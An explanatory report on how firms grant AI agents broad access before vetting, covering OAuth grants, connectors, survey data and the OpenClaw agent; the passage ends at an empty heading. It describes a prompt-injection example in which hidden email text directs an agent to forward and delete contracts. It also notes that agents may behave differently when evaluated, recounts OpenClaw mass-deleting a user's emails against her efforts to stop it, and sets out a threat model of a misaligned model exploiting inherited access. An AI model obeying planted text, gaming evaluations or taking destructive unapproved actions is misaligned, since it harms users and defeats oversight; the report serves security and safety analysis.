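# Commercial and competitive pressure to give AI agents broad access before they are vetted

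## Agents, access and vetting

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions over many steps. A chatbot can explain what to do about a late invoice, while an agent can also find the invoice, write to the supplier and correct the accounts. Companies, governments and AI developers are now connecting agents to email, code, financial records and customer data, often before anyone has tested what the agents will do with that access. Competition may be part of the reason, since an organisation that waits risks falling behind others. The practice raises familiar security problems. A more speculative worry is that a future AI system with aims of its own might already know its surroundings very well by the time it became dangerous.

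Official definitions of an agent agree on the essentials. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes systems that decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber security agencies, lists the usual parts as a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots), tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. The model reads its instructions and calls for a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This loop often repeats many times before the job ends.

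### How an agent gets access

A model cannot access anyone's email on its own. Someone has to give the surrounding software access, and there are four common ways to do this.

The crudest way to give an agent access is through the user's own login. The agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in, so it can do more or less whatever the user can do on the site. OpenAI warns users of its Atlas browser that attackers who get past its safeguards could "take actions as you on logged in sites", according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). OpenAI also offers a logged-out mode, in which the agent starts without the user's existing sign-ins. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a newer arrangement, from August 2026, in which the user types a password where the model cannot see it and the site may then stay signed in for future tasks.

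An OAuth grant is a user's consent, usually given with one click, for an app to act on their account without their password. The service that holds the data shows a prompt with the app's publisher and the permissions the app wants. If the user agrees, the service gives the app a token, a digital pass limited to those permissions. Microsoft skips the prompt when it finds an earlier consent on record, so one consent can remain in effect for a long time. The grant cannot give the app more access than the user has. In Microsoft's example, an app with permission to read all files, acting for a user named Tom, can read only the files that Tom can open.

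In Microsoft's system, an app that runs under its own identity can read every file in the organisation if it has permission to read files. Only an administrator can approve this, and Microsoft withholds some high-risk permissions from agents altogether. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* describes an equivalent for Google's office software, where an administrator can let a service account (one that belongs to a piece of software instead of a person) reach every employee's data without asking the employees.

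The remaining way is through a connector that an administrator sets up. A connector is a ready-made link between an AI product and a service such as Gmail or Slack. For customers of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an administrator can either turn on a connector and have each employee log in, or authorise it once for everyone. The agent usually has the same access rights as the employee it is working for, but a custom connector with a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can, which may be more than any one employee could open. The administrator can also restrict what the agent does, for instance by letting Claude read email but not send it, and employees cannot override those restrictions.

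### One inbox, two grants

A purchasing manager might want an agent to summarise her overnight email by eight each morning. Least privilege is the security rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires, so somebody has to work out what access the agent needs to write the summary.

Google splits access to Gmail into fourteen permissions, none of which covers only the previous night's mail. An agent that summarizes a worker's overnight email before she arrives therefore has to be given more access than it needs. The permission for headers and labels excludes the body of each message, and a few others work only while she has an add-on running. The narrowest one that would work is read-only access, which lets the agent read her whole mailbox, including years of old messages.

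If the agent instead asks for everything at once and Marta clicks "allow all", it gets the fullest Gmail permission and access to her mail settings, calendar and files.

| | Least privilege | "Allow all" |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read every message, old and new | Read, write, send and permanently delete every message |
| Mail settings | View them | Change them, including the filters that sort incoming mail |
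| Calendar | Nothing | See her calendar and those that colleagues share with her; create, change and delete events |
| Files | Nothing | Search and read every file she can open; create, share, move and trash files |
| Colleagues' mailboxes | Only what they wrote to her | The same, unless the agent runs on a service account that covers all staff |
| How long | One job each morning, on a pass that then expires | Until someone revokes it |

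The right-hand column is an example of broad access, meaning permission to read or change many of an organisation's systems, beyond what one task needs. Most of the access in that column is an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes connectors that let Claude send and forward email, delete calendar events, and share or trash files. An Anthropic guide to an earlier version describes a Gmail connector that could only read and search email. Tom's Guide covered the change in *Claude can now send Gmail emails*.

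An agent can have permission to take an action but still have to ask before using it. By default, Claude asks the user before it sends an email. In Auto mode, it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. According to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT's default for connected apps is to allow low-risk actions without a prompt. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that such settings control when ChatGPT may read or act, but don't change access in the source system. Changing a setting is therefore enough to let an agent send email without asking, because it already has permission to send.

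The difference between the two columns matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a stranger emails Marta, and the message contains hidden text telling the agent to forward every supplier contract to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when an agent follows text planted in material it reads as if it were an instruction. A read-only agent that followed the hidden text might write a misleading summary, but it could not forward anything, assuming it has no other way to send data out. The agent with the "allow all" grant could send the contracts and then permanently delete the messages.

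### Vetting

Vetting means testing a model's behaviour and limiting its permissions before it gets access. Anthropic has done some of both for Claude in Chrome, an agent that works inside the user's browser. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that planted instructions succeed less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests that combine known effective attacks. It also reports that Claude cannot open certain kinds of site, that it asks before visiting financial ones, and that an administrator can restrict it to an approved list. Despite these results and limits, Anthropic advises against using the agent on work accounts that hold sensitive company data.

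Limits on an agent's access still matter when tests go well, partly because a low attack success rate still lets some attacks through. A rate of 0.08% is one success in 1,250 attempts, and attackers can send a lot of email. The larger problem is that a test covers only the situations somebody thought to set up. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends trying agents out in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no harm), having people play the attacker, and repeating the tests as tools, models and access change. It also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that current methods only partly capture real working conditions. Withholding a permission still protects Marta's contracts if the testers overlooked something.

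Limits on access cannot prevent every failure either. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to pay them, and no permission setting will block every wrong payment while allowing every correct one. Marta's read-only agent can still leave out an email she needed to see. An organisation has to know how the model behaves to guard against such failures.

Limits on an agent's access are also hard to set. Booth and colleagues pose to their readers the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* says organisations frequently ignore least privilege with agents simply because restrictions make the agents less useful. Developers do most of the testing of models, but the organisation that adopts an agent usually decides what to connect it to, so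 either party can skip its part even when the other does its part well.

### The argument

Besides leaked contracts, some people worry about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. They worry especially about misaligned models with dangerous planning capability, the ability to plan and carry out seriously harmful action over many steps against human opposition. The argument linking this concern to hasty adoption is as follows.

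1. **Competition shortens vetting.** Developers and their customers face race dynamics, incentives that lead each competitor to take risks it would avoid if its rivals also held back. Testing takes time and tight permissions make an agent less useful, so both are tempting places to save.
2. **Agents get broad access early.** An organisation in a hurry grants access in bulk, as Marta did, instead of working out what each task needs. It does this while models are still too weak to carry out a dangerous plan.
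3. **Standing access passes to stronger models.** Standing access is permission that stays in force between tasks and passes to any newer model placed behind the same connection.
4. **Access supplies institutional knowledge.** This is knowledge of how an organisation works: its people, systems, habits, weak points and unwritten rules. Marta's mailbox would show an agent who really approves payments and which supplier she always forgives.
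5. **So a misaligned model that can plan dangerously does not start out ignorant.** A capable newcomer with no such knowledge might forge an approval from a manager who left in the spring, and someone would notice. A model with the mailbox open would know better.

The third step depends on permissions staying in place when the AI model inside an app changes. Microsoft's consent prompt shows the user which permissions an app requests and who publishes it, but not which AI model it uses, so a developer can replace the model without changing the permissions. Developers replace models routinely. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, move automatically to a newer model when OpenAI retires the old one. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* states that business and university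 workspaces automatically use the newest models. Standing access gets more use when agents run continuously. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", which stay on between conversations and keep working through whatever apps the user has connected.

The conclusion is conditional. Steps 1 to 4 do not require any model to be misaligned, and step 5 describes only what a misaligned model would know if one existed.

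### The buffer

Two dates make the fifth step more precise. For the successive models behind one organisation's agent, let D be the date they reach dangerous planning capability and A the date they get broad access. The buffer is the period from D to A, when a model can already plan dangerously but lacks broad access, so its ignorance may make its plans fail visibly.

If D is March and A is September, the buffer is six months. If A comes first, and the access passes straight to each new model, there is no buffer. Say Marta's company gave a weak model broad access in January. The model that reaches D in March inherits that access and can search her mail, calendar and files from its first hour. The company could look up A in its own records, but D is much harder to determine because it depends on a judgement about what a model could do if people were trying to stop it.

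The vetting interval is the time between a model being ready for use, whether it is weak or strong, and its receiving broad access. If Marta's company had spent November and December carefully testing the January model, the vetting interval would be two months, but there would be no buffer, because the testing finished before any model could plan dangerously. The vetting interval and the buffer overlap only when the model has already reached D. If the company held the March model back for three weeks before connecting it, A for that model would fall three weeks after D, and those weeks would count towards both. The vetting interval also includes any time a model spends waiting while nobody tests it, so a long interval doesn't prove that the vetting was careful.

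## What surveys show about how firms grant access

The argument starts with two claims about ordinary companies: that they give agents broad access early, and that they rush because of competition. Surveys from 2026 support the claim about broad access fairly well, at least for companies that already use agents, but contain very little about competition. Most of the surveys come from firms that sell products for controlling agents, so it matters who answered and exactly what they were asked.

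### How much access agents get

Cequence Security, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the research firm Enterprise Management Associates to survey 202 IT and security leaders at organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed reports that 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 33% said new agents receive just the access their task requires, while 38% said new agents get broad standing access with periodic reviews.

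At least 61% of the sample must therefore have been confident without reporting least privilege. They weren't necessarily wrong. A manager who lets an agent read a whole mailbox because Gmail offers nothing narrower could fairly say that the agent needs that access. The headline of Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* states that only 33% "actually enforce it", but a questionnaire can't establish that. EMA learned only what people said about their permissions, and some of the 33% may also be wrong about their own systems.

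The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, put similar questions to 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, although only 21% agreed strongly. The 74% figure reflects opinions about agents in general, not the share of companies with over-permissioned agents, and 18% of respondents said their organisations used no agents.

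Baron's more concrete questions are more useful. Of the respondents, 43% said their agents use shared service accounts, and 31% said agents operate under a human user's identity, which gives an agent access to everything that person can open. About half (52%) said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. Only 18% said an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions.

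Okta, which sells login and identity software, surveyed 306 security chiefs and other security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half were confident that they could identify all their agents (47%), control what those agents can access (46%) or authorise what each one does (45%). Among respondents, 21% govern agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, and another 20% leave this to whichever team deployed the agent. The 21% is about half of Baron's figure for shared accounts, probably in part because Baron's respondents could tick several arrangements.

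A survey by Deloitte, a consultancy rather than a security vendor, supports the same conclusion. Of 3,235 IT and business leaders directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes, 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells advice on AI governance.

### How often a person still has to approve

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said their AI now decides and acts alone where a person would have had to sign off a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Sixty-two per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, which is the closest any of these surveys comes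 to measuring skipped vetting.

The 70% covers companies that have loosened approval anywhere, so a company that stopped approving calendar invitations would count even if a person still approved every payment. In Baron's survey, 53% said they use human approval or review for sensitive agent actions, and 59% use policy restrictions. Darktrace, a security vendor, asked about AI in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks. It found that 70% let their AI act only with human approval, while 14% let it act independently. The two 70% figures can both be right, because the first covers any loosening of approval and Darktrace's covers a single, rather sensitive kind of work. A broader poll by ISACA, a professional body, falls somewhere between, with 36% of organisations requiring human approval for most AI-generated actions, according to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*.

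Zorz also reports that most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the least of any option. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. He said companies plan to tighten access once they understand the agent, but rarely reach that point.

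### What counts as an incident, or an agent

If companies grant agents too much access, some of those agents should have misused it by now. In several surveys, the share of organisations reporting such misuse ranges from under half to nearly all. The Cloud Security Alliance produced two surveys, one for the vendor Zenity (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026) and one for the vendor Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) covers 292 executives and 492 office workers. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) presents a survey of 804 senior decision-makers, which the security company Rubrik supported.

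| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Okta, executives only | An AI-related security incident or a close call in the past year | 58% |
| EMA for Cequence, via TechInformed | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access, including near misses | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
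| The October survey, via Zorz | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |
| Economist Enterprise with Rubrik | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

Much of the spread comes from how the surveys define an incident. More than half of EMA's 65% caught a near miss (36% of respondents), while the rest reported measurable impact on the organisation (29%). Economist Enterprise surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in revenue and agents already running, which probably have the most incidents. None of the published percentages separates a leaked customer database from an agent that opened the wrong folder.

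Surveys also differ in what they count as an "agent". Okta defined agents for executives as autonomous systems that act without human intervention, but its examples were Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, which many people know mainly as assistants that draft and suggest. In that survey, 92% of executives reported moderate or widespread use of agents. The Ponemon Institute, in a survey for the software company OpenText, counted only systems that make decisions, take actions and learn on their own. Of its 1,878 IT and security practitioners, 38% said their organisations had adopted such systems, ASIS International reports. The two surveys also sampled different groups, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledged that its respondents' estimates reflected confusion about what an autonomous agent is.

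Small samples add to the uncertainty. Even a random sample of 202 people would have a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points either way, and these respondents were not a random sample. Some published percentages describe only a handful of companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* notes that the 3.5% who usually learned of out-of-scope actions from outsiders were seven organisations.

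Sponsors can also misstate survey results. Cequence states in its release that 31% of agent pilots have been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. The figure is actually the share of respondents who chose one of those answers when EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production. Cequence also warns about the live credentials that abandoned pilots leave behind, a problem it has a commercial interest in addressing.

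These faults cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the general picture. Different researchers surveying different people have repeatedly found that many companies run agents on borrowed, shared or broad permissions, and that few can trace everything their agents do. Vendors have reasons to exaggerate this finding, but it would be harder for them to invent it from respondents' own answers about service accounts.

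### Whether competition is the reason

Only one large survey here, by Trend Micro's business security arm, TrendAI, mentions competitors in a reported result. Sapio Research questioned 3,700 business and IT decision-makers for it, according to TrendAI's *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026). TrendAI's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described those concerns as "extreme" but said they were overridden "to keep pace with competitors and internal demand".

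The 67% figure shows that people felt pressure, but not where it came from. Only the smaller result mentions competitors, and it groups them with internal demand. It could therefore include a security manager whose rival had just launched an AI product or one whose finance department kept asking for a better spreadsheet tool. It is also unclear whether "one in seven" means about 14% of all respondents or a seventh of the 67%, which would be just under 10%. TrendAI's *Organisations overlook AI risk as governance fails to keep up* (2026) puts the figure for Australia at 19%. The question was also about approving AI, which might mean a chatbot with no access to anything.

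Rachel Jin, who heads TrendAI, makes the stronger claim that deployment is "driven by competitive pressure rather than governance maturity". This is her interpretation of the results, and it may be a good one, but no respondent said it. Digiworld's *Pushing forward with AI* repeats the claim in a broader form, attributing the pressure felt by the whole 67% to competitive factors and internal demand.

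In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. The release attributes this to competitive pressure but reports no results that measure it. Rubrik Zero Labs blames pressure from boards and business leaders. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that companies risk falling behind their peers if they don't keep up, but this warning is more a small source of pressure than a finding about it.

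Respondents have been much clearer that convenience matters. 52% of the office workers in Okta's March survey had used AI tools at work without approval. When asked why, 80% of them said it was easier to use their own accounts, 78% said their team already did it, and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. Effort probably matters to engineers too. In Baron's survey, 27% said it takes at least four days to implement and maintain the login arrangements for a typical agent. Baron suggests that people may use shared accounts and inherited permissions as shortcuts when the proper setup takes that long.

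Competition is still a plausible cause of hasty access, though these surveys have barely tested it. A board that demands faster deployment may well be thinking about its rivals, and an employee who can't wait for approval may have a deadline prompted by a competitor. In Okta's June survey, 48% of security executives said their organisations put innovation ahead of security, rising to 61% among those with the least developed controls. That is a preference for speed, but the survey doesn't show the reason for it. To test the role of competition, a survey would have to ask about rivals and internal demand separately, then check whether companies in crowded markets grant broader access.

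### Companies that slow down

Apono, which also sells access controls, published almost the opposite headline in *New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI* (Avner, 2026). In December 2025, a research firm surveyed 250 senior cybersecurity professionals for Apono, all at organisations with at least 250 employees. Of these, 98% said security and data concerns had already slowed agent projects, reduced their scope or added review steps.

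Most of the 98% reported fairly mild effects. Of all respondents, 77% reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, and 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope. One extra meeting could put a company in the larger group. The sample also consists of people whose job includes raising objections, and all 250 of them agreed that attacks on agent workflows would do more damage than traditional cyberattacks. Unanimity on a prediction suggests that the question made it hard to disagree.

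Still, the finding has some support. In Okta's January 2026 *Survey: AI agent security is now a priority for enterprise buyers*, 69% of 150 decision-makers said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Few organisations seem to have stopped outright. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, only 2.5% of EMA's 202 respondents, or about five organisations, had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns.

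Apono's result deserves the same skepticism as Cequence's, because both companies sell tighter permissions. A finding that customers are moving too fast without proper controls helps sell them, and so does a finding that customers would move faster if they had those controls.

### How far AI has spread

Surveys of agent users leave out the many companies that have no agents. The US Census Bureau runs a nationally representative survey of businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. By early October the share had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the same data. Use is much higher among firms with 250 or more employees, averaging 40.7% over six surveys, according to Willison's *The U.S.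 Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Much of this use is narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special set of Census questions, found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions.

Other estimates are far higher. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) uses payment data and finds that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the great majority reported no effect on employment or productivity. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three estimates for late 2025 that ranged from 18% to 78%. TechInformed explains that the lowest is the share of firms that use AI, while the highest is the share of the labour force working at firms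 that have adopted it. A few very large employers can change the second figure substantially with almost no effect on the first.

Employees' own use of AI is growing slowly. In August 2026, Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs and 32% used it at least a few times a week. Six months earlier, the figures were 13% and 28%, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, which used a sample of 23,717.

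The figures above cover AI in general, but McKinsey, a consultancy, asked specifically about agents in an online survey that drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%, according to FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026). IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports low shares within any one function, with 12% for IT, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. The payoff has also been modest. The share of respondents who saw any contribution to operating profit was flat at 37%, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026).

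Slow adoption is weak evidence of caution, however. A plumbing firm may have no use for an agent, and a manufacturer may be waiting for a product that works. These figures put an upper limit on how many companies could have granted hasty access so far, but they don't show how carefully adopters granted it.

### Delay and broad access in the same company

A company can easily delay an agent's deployment and still give it too much access. Suppose it holds an agent back for three months while lawyers read the supplier's contract, then connects it through a service account that can open every mailbox. The delay lengthens the vetting interval but does not narrow the agent's access. This company would count among both Apono's 98% and the two-thirds of EMA's sample who did not report least privilege.

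Companies also run many agents at once. SecureWorld reports that more than 43% of EMA's respondents had between six and 20 active agents and nearly 40% had more than 20. A security chief can therefore truthfully describe one stalled project while others run on broad permissions. The security chief may never see some agents, because many teams manage their own and many employees skip approval.

The two problems may share a cause. Avner, in *Agentic AI Risk Survey*, argues that people and software have accumulated far more access than they use, and that agents inherit it. A security team that sees this has good reason to slow a project down, but an engineer on the same project may be tempted to borrow a broad permission because building a narrow one would take days. Apono sells a remedy for excess access, but Baron's answers about shared accounts and setup times fit Avner's explanation.

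If two-thirds of the large organisations scaling agents in McKinsey's survey lack least privilege, as in EMA's sample, then about 27 in every 100 large organisations are running agents at scale with more access than the task requires. For smaller organisations, the figure is about 15. These are rough estimates from two non-random samples, and including companies still experimenting with agents would raise both figures. On these numbers, broad access is normal among the minority of companies that have adopted agents at scale.

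## Employees who connect agents themselves: OpenClaw and the Vercel breach

Most of the surveys asked managers about agents they already knew of. An employee can connect an agent without asking anyone, by installing free software or clicking "allow" on a consent prompt. OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's computer, spread this way in early 2026, and several large companies soon banned it. In April, an attacker reached customers' credentials at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, through an AI tool that one employee had signed up for.

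### What OpenClaw can reach

Peter Steinberger developed OpenClaw and originally called it ClawdBot. It runs on existing models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can send emails, read messages, order concert tickets and book restaurants, according to *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026). It can also control desktop applications and remember conversations from months ago.

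According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, OpenClaw can work as designed only if it has access to the computer's root files, the user's passwords and API secrets (the keys programs use to log in to other services), and the browser's history and cookies. Cookies keep a person signed in to websites, so an agent that has them may not need a password.

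OpenClaw's security guide advises users to start with the least access that works and widen it as they gain confidence, in line with the principle of least privilege. But by default, the agent can run commands on the user's machine without asking for approval, and the sandbox is off. OpenClaw's developers defend the missing approval prompt as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user, "not a vulnerability by itself". The agent ignores messages from unknown people until the user approves a pairing code, but the guide warns that prompt injection is still possible even if only the user can message the agent.

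An OpenClaw agent may also gain new abilities over time. It performs many tasks through "skills", which combine a tool with instructions for using it. Anyone can share skills on a public site called ClawHub. *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents for weaknesses, notes that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets an agent find and add further skills by itself. A user who installs it lets the agent make some of the decisions about what it can do.

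### How fast it spread, and what researchers found

OpenAI hired Steinberger in early 2026, and OpenClaw moved to a foundation that OpenAI supports. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that a day later the project had 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 20 March it had passed 250,000, and Sergey (2026) writes in *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* that it reached that total in 60 days. A star is only a bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use. Fort also wrote that millions of people were running the software and very few were checking it for security flaws.

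The people who did check OpenClaw found many security flaws. According to ThreatCluster's *Korean Tech Firms Ban OpenClaw Due to Security Breach Risks*, a public demonstration of an attack that could run commands on a victim's machine appeared on 27 January, five days before the flaw entered the public register of vulnerabilities. Fort's company, AISLE, used its own AI system to find and help fix 15 more flaws within a couple of weeks. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit by Liu and colleagues in which about 26% of community-contributed agent skills contained vulnerabilities. Most vulnerable software isn't malicious, so the 26% is not the share of skills written to do harm. But Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) refers to public reports of plain malware packaged as a skill.

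OpenClaw's developers have repaired many ordinary bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the code under an OpenAI programme and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The project fixed everything it could act on. One lesson from the audit is that software has to keep checking permissions during a long job, or an agent may keep using access that its owner has withdrawn.

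Other weaknesses are harder to remove because they come from the product's purpose. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined Reddit discussions and security reports on GitHub and found the same kind of failure at different points in the software. The software combines outside text, the model's reasoning, its tools and its memory without clear boundaries between what the agent should trust and what it should not. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, made a similar point to Goldman, saying that developers can patch flaws but can't easily fix the agent's ability to act on its own, because that is why people want it.

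Nearly all of this is evidence of weakness rather than loss. In the best-known mishap, which involved no attacker, OpenClaw began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*, an advisory from Thailand's cyber response team, describes a Meta AI security employee who could not stop the agent from deleting the messages. Yue presumably understood the risks better than almost any other user, so the mishap is hard to attribute to ignorance.

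### Bans, test machines and exceptions

Goldman's experts expected large companies to adopt OpenClaw slowly, and Shea-Blymyer thought it was good that hobbyists were trying it first. A week after Goldman's article, Microsoft's security researchers wrote that agents like OpenClaw were "showing up fast in enterprise pilots". Pilots are small, so both accounts could be right, but companies did not have the long period of hobbyist testing that Shea-Blymyer hoped for.

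Some firms reacted within days. By 8 February the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told staff they were restricting OpenClaw, according to Financial News (2026). Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices, and a representative said the aim was to protect company information. Meta banned the software over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026). The Information reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned employees not to install it on office devices. The Dutch data protection authority warned organisations to keep such experimental agents away from systems that hold sensitive data.

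Microsoft advised against running OpenClaw on any ordinary work or personal computer. It said anyone who needed to evaluate the agent should use a separate machine or a virtual one (a simulated computer that is easily wiped), with accounts created only for the agent and no sensitive data. It also told users to assume that an attacker might succeed and to plan for regular rebuilds. UiPath, which sells automation software, built a similar setup for its own staff. Its *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes a virtual machine that an employee can start with one command and that continuously sends its logs to a central store. One design goal was to add little friction compared with a normal installation, which seems wise because employees who find the approved version tedious can download the normal one instead. Singapore's regulator IMDA collected similar advice from organisations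 that had experimented with OpenClaw, including the government's technology agency and the companies Grab and Tencent.

An isolated agent can't do much real work because it has no real data. An agent confined to a test machine with invented emails would be quite safe, but it couldn't summarise Marta's overnight mail. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* warns that even organisations with deep expertise and a high tolerance for risk would struggle to configure OpenClaw safely and still get any productive use out of it.

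Sophos, a security company, also thinks that most organisations with reasonably mature controls should be able to block OpenClaw. Sergey, writing for a company that sells AI security, calls blocking the wrong response and points to ChatGPT, which employees kept trying to use after their employers banned it. The comparison is partly fair, since about half of the office workers in Okta's survey had used AI tools without approval. Blocking the agent on work devices also doesn't stop an employee from running it at home and signing it in to a work account, so the company needs controls on the account itself.

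Companies that banned OpenClaw still support the use of agents, so a ban is a poor guide to how much access a company gives other agents. Naver has deployed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, across its whole engineering organisation, according to Anthropic. Kakao kept OpenClaw off its own network but lets customers connect it to Kakao's calendar, maps, gifts and music services, as Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw* reports. As a security measure, Kakao added a one-time token that is valid for ten minutes. These decisions are consistent with the bans, since a company may reasonably trust a supplier's managed product more than free software that each employee configures alone.

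*OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 most organisations' IT departments banned platforms like OpenClaw by default, and that companies still made only limited use of agents that run continuously. Lin was announcing a version of OpenClaw with the controls these departments had asked for, so this account helps promote the product. It is still a notable admission from inside one of the year's most popular software projects. OpenClaw spread very quickly among individuals but rather slowly among the organisations whose data most worries security experts.

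### Rivals that promised more safety

OpenClaw's popularity set off a race among vendors. In March, Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* described Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others as fast-tracking agents that businesses would find easier to accept. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run much of this software, introduced NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure and reliable. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy". Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, pitched its agent as a more secure alternative, and the data company Snowflake released one for office tasks. Anthropic, which had launched its own office agent, Claude Cowork, in January, added Dispatch, which lets users start Cowork tasks on their home or office computer from a phone.

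Competition probably raised security standards in one respect. OpenClaw had left security largely to the user, which gave rivals an easy way to distinguish themselves. The startup Genspark, for example, rents each customer a virtual computer in the cloud for $80 or $140 a month. If the agent downloads malware, the damage should stay on a machine that Genspark can reset or destroy. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes new ways for Windows to confine an agent's processes and restrict which files and networks they can reach. The OpenClaw project also got its Trail of Bits audit and its enterprise version.

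A virtual computer protects the user's laptop, but much of what people want to protect isn't on it. If Marta signs her Genspark agent in to Gmail with permission to send and delete email, it can do both from a rented machine as easily as from her own. Vendors competed hard on containment, meaning where the agent runs and what a compromised machine can damage, but there is much less sign that they competed to offer narrower permissions. Perplexity previewed a product with access to the local files on a Mac, and Lin promised that OpenClaw Enterprise would add security without weakening what agents can do. OpenAI, an early user of that version, already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Lin praised one for finding a fault, writing the fix and merging it into the company's code.

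Claims that these agents are safer than OpenClaw need better evidence than their launches supplied. Axios quotes a marketer who said Dispatch does 90% of what OpenClaw does "in a 90% more secure way", but that figure isn't a measurement. The word "fast-tracking" doesn't show that any vendor skipped a test it would otherwise have run. Competition clearly made agents available to companies that would never have allowed OpenClaw. Even if each of those agents is safer, companies may still grant more access in total.

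### The incident at Meta

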